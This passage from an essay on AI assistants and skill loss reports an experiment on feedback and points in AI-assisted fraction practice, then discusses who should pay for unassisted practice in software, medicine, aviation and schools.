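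Two of these groups got feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for in their own understanding. In two groups, one of which also got this feedback, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points weren't worth any money.

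| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the whole answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Among people who had AI, those who got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with about 60% for those who got none. The feedback raised the odds of solving a problem by an estimated 51%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% reduction to a 133% increase. Maier and colleagues call the effect significant because they had planned one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. With the usual two-sided test, the effect would narrowly miss the 5% threshold, as would the reduction in requests for answers.

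People with feedback didn't clearly do better than people who had no AI. The group with feedback alone scored 2 points higher, but with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points lower to 9 points higher. The group with both feedback and points scored slightly lower than the group without AI. The experiment also found no clear loss from AI alone, so it can't show that feedback reversed one.

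The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one with feedback alone (38%) as with AI alone (39%). But after asking for one, people who got feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% without it. People who could earn points used the assistant less, but a large share of their requests were still for complete answers, and they did no better on the test.

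The most useful part of the design may be that people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer. Maier and colleagues suggest that this discouraged copying, but they didn't test it. Fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues said they had mainly asked for answers. To find out whether the requirement made a difference, researchers would have to compare this assistant with one that gives complete answers by default. They should also test people weeks later, since the test in this study came straight after practice and most of the participants had presumably learned fractions at school.

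### Who would have to pay

Practice is easy to cut when budgets tighten. A manager who cancels it saves money this year, while the machine keeps the results looking good, as the Finnish firm's software did. If the machine fails in six years, someone else may be in charge. Practice is harder to cut when people need it to keep their licence, so airlines can't drop the required simulator exercises in a bad year. But airlines can discourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, and regulators would have to turn more of their advice into rules to prevent that.

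Competition adds to the pressure to skip practice. Suppose a software company gives its programmers one hour of practice in a 40-hour week, and their pay is 80% of its costs. The practice then accounts for 2% of its costs. If costs are 90% of revenue, the company gives up nearly a fifth of its profit unless it raises prices. A rival that skips practice can charge less, and customers won't notice the difference until something serious goes wrong.

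A rule that applied to both companies would remove the rival's advantage, and customers would probably pay most of the 2%. Programmers don't need a licence, so the rule would have to come from whoever oversees the systems they work on. Low-risk software, such as an app for holiday photos, wouldn't need one. A banking regulator could require each change to a payment system to be approved by someone who can explain it, and could test a sample of these approvers without AI. Large customers could put the same condition in their contracts.

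If unassisted practice makes doctors miss more growths, it harms the patients they examine during it. Future patients get much of the benefit, so it is unfair to leave the harm with whoever has an appointment that day. Hospitals should tell patients about the sessions and let them refuse. Health services or insurers could pay for recordings, simulators and second looks with the software on, and the bodies that certify specialists could require an unaided test. Without extra money, such a requirement would mean fewer appointments.

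Governments already pay for arithmetic practice through schools, and they can protect estimation skills by testing them in exams without calculators. Adults who do long division for enjoyment can pay for it themselves.

AI companies could build reminders and deliberate requests for answers into their assistants at little cost. Maier and colleagues suggest showing such feedback by default in general-purpose assistants, so that learners don't have to choose a special study mode. But a company that earns more when people hand over more work has a reason not to, and users who find the reminders annoying can switch to a competitor. Schools and employers that buy assistants for thousands of people can more easily insist on these features. Before signing a contract, they could also ask for evidence from tests taken with the assistant switched off.
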